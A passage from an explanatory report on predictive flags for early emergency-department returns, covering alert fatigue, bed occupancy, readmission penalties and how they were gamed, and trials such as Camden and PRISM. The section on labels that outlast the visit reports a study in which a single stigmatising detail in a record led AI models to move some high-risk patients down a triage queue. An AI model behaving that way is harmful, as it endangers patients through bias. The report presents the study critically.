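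Alerts did best when they came with specific advice on treatment. In those studies, the kidney injury was 15% less likely to get worse. But advice doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 2,208 inpatients in China in which the alert came with recommended steps. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injuries, but the patients' kidney and other outcomes were no better. A return flag gives doctors less guidance than a kidney alert because it isn't tied to a particular organ or treatment.

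Many doctors will stop reading the flag. If 15 doctors share the example department's discharges, each sees about 240 flags a year, of which about ten precede a return admission. Those patients may well come back when someone else is on duty, so the doctor might not hear about most of them. To the doctor, the flag will seem almost always wrong. Ignoring it prevents needless admissions, but the patients who could have benefited from a second examination don't get one.

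### Wrong advice and false reassurance

Doctors who do read a flag may trust it too much. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment on this by Jabbour and colleagues, though it concerned diagnosis, not return visits. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

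Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. This could reveal that the biased model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even with the image, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over seeing its predictions alone could be due to chance.

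At these rates, a model that misled clinicians in one case out of five would cancel the benefit from the other four. The comparison with a return-visit score is loose, because such a score doesn't name a disease and the clinicians were reading written cases, not examining patients. But a display that lists the reasons for a flag could narrow a doctor's thinking. If the woman's flag appears with "three visits this year" beside it, the doctor's attention may shift from her gallbladder to how she copes at home.

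Clinicians who accept a wrong warning may also be wrongly reassured when a patient has no flag. This matters because 246 of the example department's 390 return admissions follow a discharge without a flag. Suppose extra care prevents a tenth of the return admissions among flagged patients, or about 14 a year. If doctors became a little less careful with unflagged patients, and return admissions in that group rose by 6%, the 14 extra cases would cancel the benefit. The average risk for an unflagged patient would rise from 0.53% to 0.56%, a change too small for any doctor to notice.

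The design of the display can make this more or less likely. In the workflow that Juang and colleagues propose, a low predicted risk lets the discharge go ahead, which could easily look like official approval. A department could instead mark only the flagged patients, so that no one sees a green "low risk" label beside a patient who is about to be sent home. An experienced doctor could still draw conclusions from a missing flag, but the display wouldn't encourage it.

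### Labels that outlast the visit

A flag that stays in the record may affect how staff treat the patient next time. "High risk of return" is meant to indicate that a patient's illness may be getting worse, but a tired nurse could take it to mean that the patient comes in too often. The nurse might then take a complaint less seriously just when the patient most needs attention.

Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that a single stigmatising detail in a patient's record led AI models to move some high-risk patients down the queue. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas took emergency records from two American hospital systems and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which patient should go first, then changed one detail in the record, running 221,556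 tests in all. The finding may or may not hold for nurses and doctors.

The experiment doesn't show that a return flag would have the same effect as an insult. But hospitals are starting to test language models for triage, so a program could read a flag that another program wrote into the record at an earlier visit. The simplest precaution is to remove the flag from view once the 72 hours are over, when it is no longer useful for the patient's care. The department can keep a separate copy to check how well the score works.

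### From extra admissions to full beds

Each extra admission occupies a bed that someone else might need. Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, gives the average number of beds that a stream of patients will fill:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of patients in hospital at one time, λ (lambda) is the average number who arrive per day, and W is their average stay in days. For example, if two patients a day arrive for 100 days and each stays 2.5 days, they use 500 bed-days, which is the same as five beds occupied for the whole 100 days. The law holds for long-run averages even if patients arrive in clusters and some stay much longer than others.

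The example department's 723 extra admissions come to about two a day, so they fill five beds. The 29 avoided return admissions free less than half a bed. The next table shows how these figures change with the share of flagged patients whom doctors admit. The lowest share assumes that a flag changes decisions about as often as the kidney alert led to an intravenous drip, which was in about four patients out of 100.

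| Share of flagged patients admitted | Extra admissions a year | Return admissions removed | Fall in the count | Beds filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 145 | 6 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 10% | 362 | 14 | 3.7% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 723 | 29 | 7.4% | 5 |

Five more patients would make little difference to a hospital with 30 empty beds, but if the hospital is full, they usually have to wait in the ED. Staff call it boarding when a doctor has decided to admit a patient but the patient stays in the ED because no ward bed is free. Boarding takes up space that new arrivals need.

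### Boarding and later returns

Kim, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Overcrowding in the Emergency Department on Return Visit*, show how much of an ED's space boarders can take up. The adult ED of their 2,000-bed hospital in Seoul has 41 beds and 20 recliner chairs. The median number of boarders was 14, and a quarter of the time there were more than 26. The number tended to rise from Monday to Friday and fall on Friday afternoon, so an extra admission on a Thursday night would cause more trouble than the same admission on a Sunday.

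Little's law can also estimate how long these patients waited. The ED admitted about 46 patients a day. With a median of 14 boarding, the average wait for a ward bed was about seven hours (14 ÷ 46 = 0.3 days), or somewhat longer, because the mean number of boarders was probably above the median. If two more admissions a day left five more patients boarding, the average wait would rise to more than nine hours. That delay would affect everyone admitted through the ED, most of whom would never have had a flag.

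Kim and colleagues then asked whether crowding leads to more returns. They followed 87,360 discharges from October 2017 to June 2019, 4.3% of which were followed by a return within 72 hours. For each patient, they counted the people in the ED, those still being assessed and those boarding, both soon after the patient arrived and in the last hour before the patient left. They considered the ED crowded when a count was in the top quarter of its range.

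Patients who arrived when many others were boarding had about 10% higher odds of an early return (odds ratio 1.10 over the first four hours, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.20). The researchers think that when beds are scarce, doctors become more reluctant to admit and send some patients home too soon. If so, a flag that leads to unnecessary admissions could cause early returns among other patients. For example, a doctor might admit a flagged patient who didn't need a bed, and the next day another doctor, with no beds free, might send home an unflagged patient with pneumonia who needed one.

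But the rest of the results are mixed. Boarding in the last hour before departure had no significant effect on returns. When the ED as a whole was crowded at departure, returns were less common (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.82 to 0.96). Some patients who had waited for hours in a packed department may have been unwilling to come back, or may have gone to a different hospital, where the study could not count them. This is more likely than rushed discharges making patients healthier, and it would mean that crowding can improve the return rate by driving patients away.

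Among patients who did return, admission was more common if the ED had been crowded when they first arrived (odds ratio 1.28 for the first hour), but boarding made no significant difference. The researchers tested nine measures of crowding against two outcomes, and six of the 18 results were statistically significant. Chance alone would usually produce fewer, but the measures overlap and several results are only just significant. Most of the earlier studies that Kim and colleagues cite found no effect of crowding on returns. One came from a Swedish hospital that, when it is full, keeps the ED clear by moving boarding patients into ward corridors.

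Even if the 10% is right, one more crowded day would add only about one return, because the example department has about 11 early returns for each day of discharges. A manager watching the return count could easily conclude that the extra admissions had worked, even though their main harms, such as long waits and rushed assessments, fell on people the count leaves out. Kim and colleagues cite research linking crowded EDs to more misdiagnoses and medication errors, and the patients affected appear in the return count only if they are sent home and come back to the same hospital.

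Kim and colleagues propose a follow-up service for high-risk patients who go home when the hospital is full, which would be a good use for a flag. A department could assign more nurses to follow-up calls on days with many boarders, when doctors are most likely to send home someone they would otherwise have admitted.

### Attention taken from other patients

Senior doctors' time is in short supply, as beds are. If a senior doctor spends 20 minutes on each of ten flagged patients a day, that leaves 200 fewer minutes for everything else. Spread evenly over the other 127 patients who go home that day, the loss is about a minute and a half each. Most of them would not miss it, but it is long enough to ask a patient to repeat the instructions back. The loss is also unlikely to be spread evenly, and would probably fall on whoever was waiting at the time.

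Evidence that patients compete for attention comes from hospital wards, where staff look after the same people for days. UChicago Medicine's *The neighborhood effect* describes research on ward patients who have a crisis, such as a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care. After one patient on a typical 20-bed ward had a crisis, the odds that another would have one in the next six hours rose by about 18%. The obvious explanation is that doctors and nurses had gathered around the first patient and were slower to notice the second getting worse.

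The Hospitalist gives some reasons for caution. The effect was small, and overall mortality was no different among patients whose neighbours had a crisis. The increase was also not significant at night, when there are fewer staff and competition for their time should be worst, although gaps in the data may have hidden an effect. The increase may also reflect good care. After one crisis, staff may check everyone else more carefully and move a second patient to intensive care sooner than they otherwise would, and that transfer would count as another crisis.

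Responding to a return flag takes much less time than responding to a cardiac arrest, so the ward research at most makes it plausible that flags draw care away from other patients. The risk depends heavily on who does the extra work. Hiring a nurse to phone flagged patients takes no staff away from the people in the waiting room, but if a nurse already on shift makes the calls, patients in the ED have one nurse fewer for two and a half hours a day.

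### An AI triage tool that seems to have helped

*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) reports an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of an AI tool that advises nurses at triage, when they decide how urgently each new arrival needs to be seen. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified the patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the emergency department faster. This is evidence that software advice doesn't have to distract staff or fill beds.

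A score can help more easily at triage, however. Nurses have to put patients in some order with or without a tool, so better advice improves a decision they already make, whereas a return flag usually creates new work. Triage advice also arrives at the start of the visit, when staff can still act on it in the ordinary course of care. At discharge, the main decision left to change is whether the patient goes home, and keeping the patient takes up a bed.

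False alarms are probably less of a burden at triage too. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and pooled four that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults. The average AUC was 0.87. Under the review's assumptions, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and wrongly raise the priority of 45 to 120 others. That is about three or four extra false alarms for each additional critical illness caught, compared with 24 for each return admission that the example department's flag identifies. A false alarm at triage is also less of a burden than a needless admission, because it moves a patient up the queue rather than filling a bed for two days.

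These figures are projections, and Ashour and El-Banna conclude that nobody has yet established that AI triage improves patients' outcomes. Faster flow could come partly from sending people home sooner, and some of the time saved might then be lost to early returns. A department that already uses a triage tool should check whether this is happening before it adds a return flag. If so, the flag would direct extra attention to patients whom the triage tool had helped to rush out.

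## When the return rate is rewarded or punished

A doctor who sees a flag may admit a patient out of caution. If the hospital also loses money when patients come back, staff have another reason to act, and some of the quickest ways to reduce returns don't help patients. The best-studied example is the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in the United States, under which the public insurer Medicare cuts its payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. Unlike a return-visit flag, the programme concerns patients who have already been inpatients, but many of them come back through an ED, where a doctor decides whether to readmit them.

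### How the penalty works

Congress passed the law in March 2010, and the penalties began in October 2012. *Mandated report* (2018), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains the rules. Medicare started with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added chronic lung disease, hip and knee replacements, and heart bypass surgery. For each condition, it compares a hospital's readmission rate over three years with the rate it would expect for patients of the same age, sex and health. A hospital with a higher rate than expected loses part of its base payment for every Medicare inpatient, originally up to 1% and now up to 3%.

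In fiscal year 2018, 81% of hospitals lost money to readmission penalties. The average penalty was only $217,000, but one excess readmission for heart failure costs the hospital almost five times as much as the original admission, and one after a hip or knee replacement costs more than 20 times as much. The target also changes, because a hospital has to keep up with the others to avoid a penalty. MedPAC had proposed a fixed target and a penalty equal to the cost of the excess readmissions. Congress adopted neither, but it told Medicare to compare hospitals with others that treat a similar share of poor patients.

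### How far readmissions fell

Zuckerman (2016) followed Medicare patients at 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. After adjustment for age and illness, readmissions fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for the three conditions first subject to penalties and from 15.3% to 13.1% for conditions without a penalty. About 3.1 points of the 3.7-point drop for the penalized conditions came between the passage of the law and the first penalties, and the rate changed little afterward. That timing is understandable because Medicare based the first penalties on readmissions from July 2008 to June 2011, so a hospital that waited until the penalties began in October 2012 would have acted too late to avoid them.

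Unadjusted readmission rates fell less. MedPAC found that between 2010 and 2016, they dropped by 3.0 percentage points after heart attacks, 2.2 after heart failure, 1.7 after pneumonia and 0.7 for conditions outside the programme.

### Fuller records of illness

A risk-adjusted rate can fall without any change in the number of readmissions. In simplified form, the calculation is:

adjusted rate = average rate × (actual readmissions ÷ expected readmissions)

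Suppose the average readmission rate is 20%, and a hospital has 20 readmissions among 100 patients when Medicare expects 20. Its adjusted rate is 20%. If the hospital then records more of the patients' illnesses, its patients appear sicker and the expected number might rise to 21. The adjusted rate would drop to about 19%, although the same 20 people came back.

Something like this happened across the country. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, trace it to a change in the electronic form for Medicare claims, which raised the number of diagnoses a hospital could list from nine or ten to 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, after most hospitals had switched to the new form, 70% listed eleven or more.

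Ody and colleagues recalculated each patient's risk from only the first nine diagnoses on each claim to remove the effect. In the 30 months before the penalties, the decline beyond the earlier trend shrank from 1.04 percentage points a year to 0.54, or by 48%. That still left a real drop of about 1.35 points over those 30 months.

They also question the usual evidence that the penalty caused the drop, which is that readmissions fell by more percentage points for penalised conditions than for others. Penalised conditions started with higher rates, so they would lose more points even if every rate fell by the same proportion. A fall of a tenth takes 2.2 points off a rate of 22% but only 1.6 off a rate of 16%. When Ody and colleagues allowed for this, the difference between the groups disappeared. They conclude that the programme either had no effect or lowered readmissions everywhere, by about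 half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

I would not go quite as far as "nothing", because one comparison in MedPAC's report doesn't depend on coding. Unadjusted readmissions fell by 13.2% for penalised conditions and 4.5% for the rest. Each percentage is relative to its own starting rate, so the different starting rates don't explain the gap, but changes in who was admitted to hospital might.

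The adjusted rate could improve without anyone cheating, so this is not the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Medicare's formula makes deliberate manipulation hard because it leaves out many diagnoses that a hospital records only during the stay in question. An ED that adjusts its return rate for illness could still be misled by the same kind of improvement. If it installs new record software in the same month that it introduces its flag, it should report the unadjusted rate too.

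### Observation stays and ED visits

A patient under observation receives hospital care, sometimes on the same ward and from the same staff as inpatients, but the hospital never formally admits them. Medicare pays for observation as outpatient care and doesn't count it as a readmission. It also doesn't count an ED visit that ends with the patient going home. So a hospital can treat a returning patient in either way without having the return counted as a readmission.

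In Zuckerman's data, observation stays within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7% for the penalised conditions, while readmissions fell by 3.7 points. If every extra observation stay had replaced a readmission, only 1.6 points of the improvement would remain. But Zuckerman found no evidence that the rise in observation stays explained the fall in readmissions. Observation stays had been rising before the law, their growth did not speed up significantly when it passed, and the hospitals where they grew most were not the ones where readmissions fell most. Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues disputed that conclusion in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2016), a letter to the journal.

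Medicare had given hospitals other reasons to use observation. From 2010, its auditors refused to pay for some short admissions they judged unnecessary, and a later rule discouraged admitting patients likely to stay fewer than two midnights. These policies affected patients whether or not they had recently been in hospital.

Congress asked MedPAC to resolve the question. The table shows MedPAC's estimates of the change from 2010 to 2016 in the share of patients returning within 30 days, in percentage points and adjusted for illness.

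| Reason for the first stay | Any return, including ED visits | Readmission or observation | Readmission alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +0.7 | −1.7 | −3.4 |
| Heart failure | −0.2 | −2.1 | −3.3 |
| Pneumonia | +0.2 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| Chronic lung disease | +0.3 | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| Hip or knee replacement | +0.8 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| All five conditions | +0.3 | −1.7 | −2.8 |
| Conditions without a penalty | +0.7 | −1.5 | −2.2 |

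Patients came back to hospital about as often in 2016 as in 2010, but fewer of them were admitted as inpatients. MedPAC does not blame the readmission penalty for the extra ED visits and observation stays, because these grew just as much for conditions without a penalty. Recently discharged patients also accounted for nearly the same share of all ED visits in both years (4.6% and 4.7%). These are good reasons to doubt that the penalty was the cause. But MedPAC also says that observation stays offset only a small share of the fall in readmissions, although they rose by 1.0 point while readmissions fell by 2.8, an offset of more than a third.

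In *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019) counted every return after 3 million stays for the three original conditions between January 2012 and September 2015. By the end of that period, there was about one fewer readmission per 100 discharges than at the start, but one more observation stay and one more ED visit, so total returns had risen. Wadhera and colleagues suspect that hospitals had become better at treating returning patients without admitting them, rather than at preventing returns. However, their data begin in 2012, after most of the fall in readmissions had happened, so they offer little evidence of how hospitals achieved it.

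The first stay can also go uncounted. If a hospital keeps a patient with chest pain under observation instead of admitting them, Medicare does not count a later admission as a readmission after that stay. In *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022) analysed 8.9 million hospital stays, using only the first nine diagnoses, and counted observation stays as both first stays and returns. This reduced the measured fall in readmissions for penalised conditions from 1.48 percentage points to 0.66. By Medicare's definition, readmissions had fallen 0.35 points more for these conditions than for others, but that difference disappeared when observation stays were included.

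When Sabbatini and colleagues counted observation stays only as returns, penalised conditions kept most of their advantage, at 0.31 points. The advantage disappeared only when observation stays also counted as first stays. Observation stays made up 21% of stays for the other conditions, compared with 4% for the penalised ones. So the comparison went wrong mainly because Medicare's definition had left out a growing share of patients with the other conditions, and the findings do not prove that hospitals were hiding readmissions.

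*Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence that doctors changed their decisions. Among discharged patients who came back to an ED, the programme was associated with a 1.4% decrease in readmissions, and a 1.2% decrease among those with problems that usually call for admission. The effect is small, but the second group is the one that a doctor's reluctance to admit could really harm.

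The penalty does not count ED visits or observation stays, yet many patients return this way. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) found that these visits and stays made up 27% of returns at one Milwaukee centre between 2015 and 2023.

Treating people without admitting them isn't necessarily bad for them. Observation costs Medicare about a fifth as much as an average admission, and many patients would prefer one night in hospital to five, although some pay more out of pocket for observation. MedPAC estimates that in 2016 Medicare spent $1.73 billion less on readmissions than it would have at 2010 rates, and only $0.24 billion more on observation and ED visits. But this is a saving on the treatment of returning patients, so a hospital that reports it as better discharge planning is misdescribing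 it.

An ED can remove returns from its own count in the same way. If the woman with abdominal pain comes back on Wednesday and spends the night under observation, that is an early return, but it may not count as a return admission under the hospital's rules. A department that judges its flag by return admissions should count observation stays too.

### Returns after the deadline

A readmission on day 31 carries no penalty, so a hospital has a reason to delay one that would fall on day 29. The 72-hour limit for ED returns makes delay even easier. A nurse who phones the woman on Wednesday and hears that the pain is worse could send her back to the ED that night, or avoid a counted return by offering her a clinic appointment on Friday. A Friday appointment may be safe for some patients but too late for her.

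Hospitals can check whether staff are delaying returns until after the deadline by plotting returns by day. If better care prevents returns, the number should fall before the deadline and stay down afterwards. A drop on day three followed by a rise on days four and five would suggest delay. For a flag, counting returns over a full week alongside the 72-hour figure would be enough to show this pattern.

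### The dispute over deaths

The most serious charge against the programme is that it caused deaths by making hospitals reluctant to readmit patients who needed a bed. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018) examined 115,245 discharges of heart failure patients from 416 hospitals. HealthExec's *Readmissions penalties don't increase mortality rates* reports that adjusted death rates after discharge rose from 7.2% to 8.6% at 30 days and from 31.3% to 36.3% at one year, while readmissions fell.

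In 2018, Wadhera's team published a larger study of more than 8 million hospital stays. According to NEJM Journal Watch, deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose by 0.22 percentage points among patients with heart failure or pneumonia after Congress announced the programme. Heart attack patients had no such increase. Medicare patients had about 360,000 stays for heart failure a year in the team's later data, so a rise of 0.22 points would mean about 800 more deaths a year among heart failure patients alone.

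Whether deaths appear to have risen can depend on whether they are counted from admission or from discharge. Suppose 12 of every 100 heart failure patients die within 45 days of entering hospital, five on the ward and seven after going home. A few years later, 12 still die, but more of them choose to spend their last days at home or in a hospice, so three die on the ward and nine after discharge. The death rate after discharge has risen from 7.4% (7 of 95) to 9.3% (9 of 97), although the rate counted from admission is still 12%.

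Wadhera's team tested for this by counting all deaths within 45 days of admission. MDedge reports that the programme was not significantly linked to higher mortality for any of the three conditions by that measure. Hospice care also matters in Gupta's data, because its use doubled between 2010 and 2014. MedPAC notes that when Gupta's team left out hospice patients, the rise in 30-day deaths was no longer statistically significant. The rise in one-year deaths shrank but remained.

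*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) looked at deaths during and after the hospital stay. Healthcare Dive says a study from that autumn, apparently this one, found no link between the programme and either kind of death.

MedPAC also combined deaths in hospital with those in the next 30 days, and extended the data to 2016. Unadjusted deaths rose for heart failure but fell for heart attacks and pneumonia. After adjustment for how ill patients were, deaths fell for all the penalised conditions. The commission attributes the difference to hospitals no longer admitting the milder cases. Heart failure admissions per person on Medicare fell by 14%, which would leave sicker patients on the wards.

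I find this plausible but less reassuring than the commission does, because it relies on the kind of adjustment that fuller coding distorts. If longer lists of diagnoses made readmission rates look too good, they could do the same for death rates. MedPAC concedes that coding may account for part of the fall and offers other signs that the patients were sicker. Fuller coding could also inflate one of these, a higher risk score from the previous year's diagnoses. But more of the patients also needed intensive care and fewer could go home to look after themselves, and neither of those signs depends on how many diagnoses were recorded.

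Another approach is to check whether deaths rose most at the hospitals that cut readmissions most. An earlier study by Dharmarajan and colleagues found that they did not, and MedPAC found the same with newer data. For heart failure, both found a correlation of 0.066 between the change in readmissions and the change in deaths, so hospitals that cut readmissions more also did very slightly better on deaths. These results make large, widespread harm unlikely. They can't rule out a smaller harm, because general improvements in a hospital's care will lower both figures and could hide a few deaths among patients whom its ED should have readmitted.

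On balance, the evidence doesn't show that the programme raised deaths overall. The case for harm is strongest for heart failure, where the one-year result held with hospice patients excluded, and the question remains open. For an ED, the lesson is to count deaths from arrival at the index visit for every patient, whether admitted or sent home.

### Counting days instead of readmissions

Medicare's "excess days in acute care" measures already close some of the gaps. They add up the time that patients spend in an ED, under observation or back on a ward in the 30 days after discharge, and compare the total with the number of days expected for similar patients. A five-day readmission adds five days, a one-day observation stay adds one, and an ED visit adds half a day. The readmission measure would count the first as one readmission and ignore the other two. Hospitals still gain by replacing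 a readmission with observation, but only in proportion to the time it saves.

These measures belong to a reporting programme that is separate from the penalty. A hospital that fails to submit its data loses a quarter of its annual payment increase, regardless of its results. The *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the latest changes. From fiscal year 2028, the measures for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia will include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of people on Medicare, and will use two years of data instead of three. A new measure for diabetes follows in 2029.

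The penalty itself still counts only readmissions. The rule for fiscal year 2026 made similar changes to the penalty's six measures, effective in fiscal year 2027, according to RISE's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals*. The revised measures include Medicare Advantage patients, but the size of the penalty still depends on traditional Medicare payments alone, according to BDO's *5 Key Updates in the Medicare FY26 IPPS and LTCH PPS*. The measures also cover a shorter period, which gives hospitals credit for improvements sooner, but having fewer years of data makes results noisier at small hospitals. CMS will add readmissions after sepsis to the penalty in fiscal year 2030, after sending hospitals two years of confidential results.

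An ED could count days as Medicare does, but it should start when the patient first arrives instead of at discharge, so that an admission at the index visit counts too. Admitting the flagged woman for two nights would add two days. Sending her home would add 0.2 days on average, because she has a 4% chance of a return admission lasting about five days. Needless admissions would therefore make the department's figure worse. A death adds no days, so the department would still have to report deaths separately.

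### Targets for EDs and for individual doctors

In 2011, England introduced an indicator that applies directly to EDs and counts unplanned reattendances within seven days. The original guidance treated a rate above 5% as a cause for concern. The indicator included patients whom another health professional had sent back. This closed a loophole, but it also meant that if the woman's family doctor heard about her fever on Tuesday and rightly sent her in, her visit would count against the ED.

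Some departments would struggle to meet a threshold of 5%. At the 72-hour rate that Hong and colleagues found, the example department has 4,450 early returns a year and would have to cut at least 1,950 of them to reach 5%. If only 5 to 10% of returns are directly tied to earlier care, as one of the Taiwanese studies reported, perfect care at the index visit would prevent at most 445. The department would have to achieve the rest of the reduction by improving access to family doctors, which it largely cannot control, or by discouraging people from coming back.

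Some schemes pay for effort instead of results. Wales, for example, paid general practices to manage high-risk patients around the time it was testing PRISM, a risk score for emergency admissions. Paying for effort gives staff less reason to distort the count of returns, though they may do the paperwork and little else.

Return rates are an even worse guide to the quality of individual doctors. If 15 doctors share the example department's 390 return admissions, each has an average of 26 a year. Even if all 15 were equally good and saw identical patients, chance alone would typically give the luckiest about 17 and the unluckiest about 35, so a league table would show one doctor with twice as many return admissions as another. Over three years, the totals would typically range from about 63 to 93. That is a smaller relative difference, but still large enough to embarrass a doctor unfairly.

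Doctors can also lower their own return rate by admitting more patients, but Coussens and Ly did not find that doing so saves lives. Ranking doctors by return admissions would tend to favour those who admit many patients, and the others would soon learn to admit more.

Telling doctors what happened to their patients, one case at a time, would be more useful. A doctor who sent home a woman with abdominal pain on Monday may never hear that a surgeon removed her gallbladder on Thursday. A doctor with about 26 return admissions a year would get one short message a fortnight, and could open the chart and judge whether the first visit should have gone differently. The department should not use the messages for pay or appraisal, or doctors will start reading them as a score.

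## Testing the flag before relying on it

Old records can show how well a score predicts returns, but not what happens to patients once staff act on it. Comparing flagged patients before and after the flag is switched on can be badly misleading, as a well-known American programme for frequent hospital patients shows.

### Camden and regression to the mean

The Camden Coalition works in Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the United States. It used daily hospital data to find patients who were repeatedly admitted to hospital. Nurses, social workers and health workers then visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The programme drew national attention and spread to other cities before anyone had tested it in a randomised trial.

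*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that trial, which randomly assigned 800 hospital inpatients to the programme or to usual care. Patients in the programme group got an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls, far more help than an ED could give.

Everyone in the programme group had been in hospital in the six months before joining, because this was a condition of entry. In the six months after joining, 62.3% went back, so a before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 38 percentage points. But the usual-care group had met the same condition, and 61.7% of them went back, so their admission rate fell by about as much without the programme.

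The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme value to be closer to average when measured again. Illnesses flare up and settle, and the Coalition met its patients during a flare-up. The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Only about a third of the programme group had been in hospital twelve to eighteen months before joining, and against that baseline the programme seems to have raised admissions by 29 percentage points. In *Hospital spending and 'regression to the mean'* (Finkelstein, 2020), the lead researcher recalls that the programme group's results looked very encouraging on their own.

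A return-visit score that counts recent visits also flags people who are going through a temporary bad spell. If the example department compared its flagged patients' visits in the month before the flag with those in the month after, it would probably see a fall even if the nurse called none of them.

The programme may still have reduced readmissions, since the trial's confidence interval includes a fall of up to six percentage points, about a tenth of the usual rate. Staff also managed both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven for only 28% of patients. Some patients had no telephone or stable home.

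Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the trial in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*. They trained a model on the programme group to predict who would engage, then applied it to both groups. Among the fifth of patients rated most likely to engage, 19.0% of the programme group and 31.2% of the usual-care group were back in hospital within 30 days. This large difference comes from only 156 people and is one of many comparisons, and three of the five researchers worked for the Coalition. The model was also trained on the same programme patients it then ranked. If it fitted them too closely, the top fifth of the programme group could have been healthier from the start than the top fifth of the usual-care group.

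### A readmission flag in Philadelphia

One way to reduce the problem is to track the rate among all patients, not just flagged ones, and to account for the trend before the change. Baillie, VanZandbergen and colleagues did this in *The Readmission Risk Flag* at the three hospitals of the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Unlike a flag in an ED, theirs appeared when patients were admitted and predicted readmission within 30 days of discharge.

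The flag marked patients with two or more admissions in the past year. These were 18% of patients, and about 30% of them came back, twice the average rate. From September 2011, every nurse, doctor, pharmacist and social worker could see the flag on their patient list. The health system asked staff to take extra care when discharging these patients, for example by checking their medicines and arranging help at home.

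The readmission rate was 14.4% in the two years before the flag and 15.1% in the year after. Baillie and colleagues fitted a line to the monthly rates and found no jump or change of slope when the flag appeared.

The study suggests that the flag may have predicted too poorly, or found patients whose readmissions nobody could prevent. Staff may not have used it, or the hospitals may not have had the extra help in place. The study cannot show which of these explanations is right because nobody formally recorded what staff did when they saw a flag. An ED that tests its own flag should record this from the first day.

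### The Welsh PRISM trial

The largest test of a risk score for emergency admissions took place in general practices in south Wales. The score, PRISM, estimates each registered patient's chance of an emergency admission in the next year, so it covers a whole population over a much longer period than a return-visit score. Its AUC was 0.749, almost the same as that of the return-admission model at Zhang's third ED.

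*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that followed 230,099 patients at 32 practices. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice starts without the risk-prediction software and each group of practices receives it at a randomly assigned time. The practices still waiting show what would have happened without it. Each practice also got a two-hour training session, a handbook, and support from two local doctors, but could decide for itself how to use the scores.

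Hospital use rose instead of falling. Snooks and colleagues report increases of 1% in emergency admissions, 3% in ED attendances, 5% in outpatient visits and 3% in time in hospital. Costs to the National Health Service rose by £76 per person a year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106), although the software cost only 11p per person in its first year. Deaths did not differ detectably; NIHR, the public body that funded the trial, gives rates of 9.25 per 1,000 people a year with PRISM and 9.58 without.

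The percentages need care, because they come from an analysis of logarithms. The table sets them beside the same results in ordinary units.

| Outcome per person per year | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Adjusted difference | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.005 | +1% |
| ED attendances | 0.36 | 0.36 | +0.006 | +3% |
| Outpatient visits | 1.70 | 1.72 | +0.035 | +5% |
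| Days in hospital | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.010 | +3% |

Most people have no admissions in a year and a few have many, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus each person's rate. On that scale, going from no days in hospital to one counts about 20 times as much as going from 29 to 30. Suppose that, in a group of ten people, one spends 30 days in hospital and the others spend none. The next year, one spends 20 days, three spend two days each and the rest spend none. Total days have fallen from 30 to 26, but the average on the log scale has nearly doubled.

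PRISM may have led to more people going into hospital and fewer staying very long. After adjustment, there were five extra admissions per 1,000 people a year, an increase of about 3%. Total days in hospital, which matter when beds are short, did not rise.

### Why admissions might have risen

Snooks and colleagues suggest that the score, together with payments for reviewing high-risk patients, alerted staff to unmet needs and made them more willing to admit patients. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021) interviewed doctors and managers at 18 of the practices for *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*. In one account that fits this explanation, a GP described calling patients in to make care plans and said, "we ended up admitting them because we'd seen them and they looked unwell."

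Some of those admissions may have been good care. A patient who looks unwell at a planned review may need to be admitted, but the trial's main outcome counts that as a failure.

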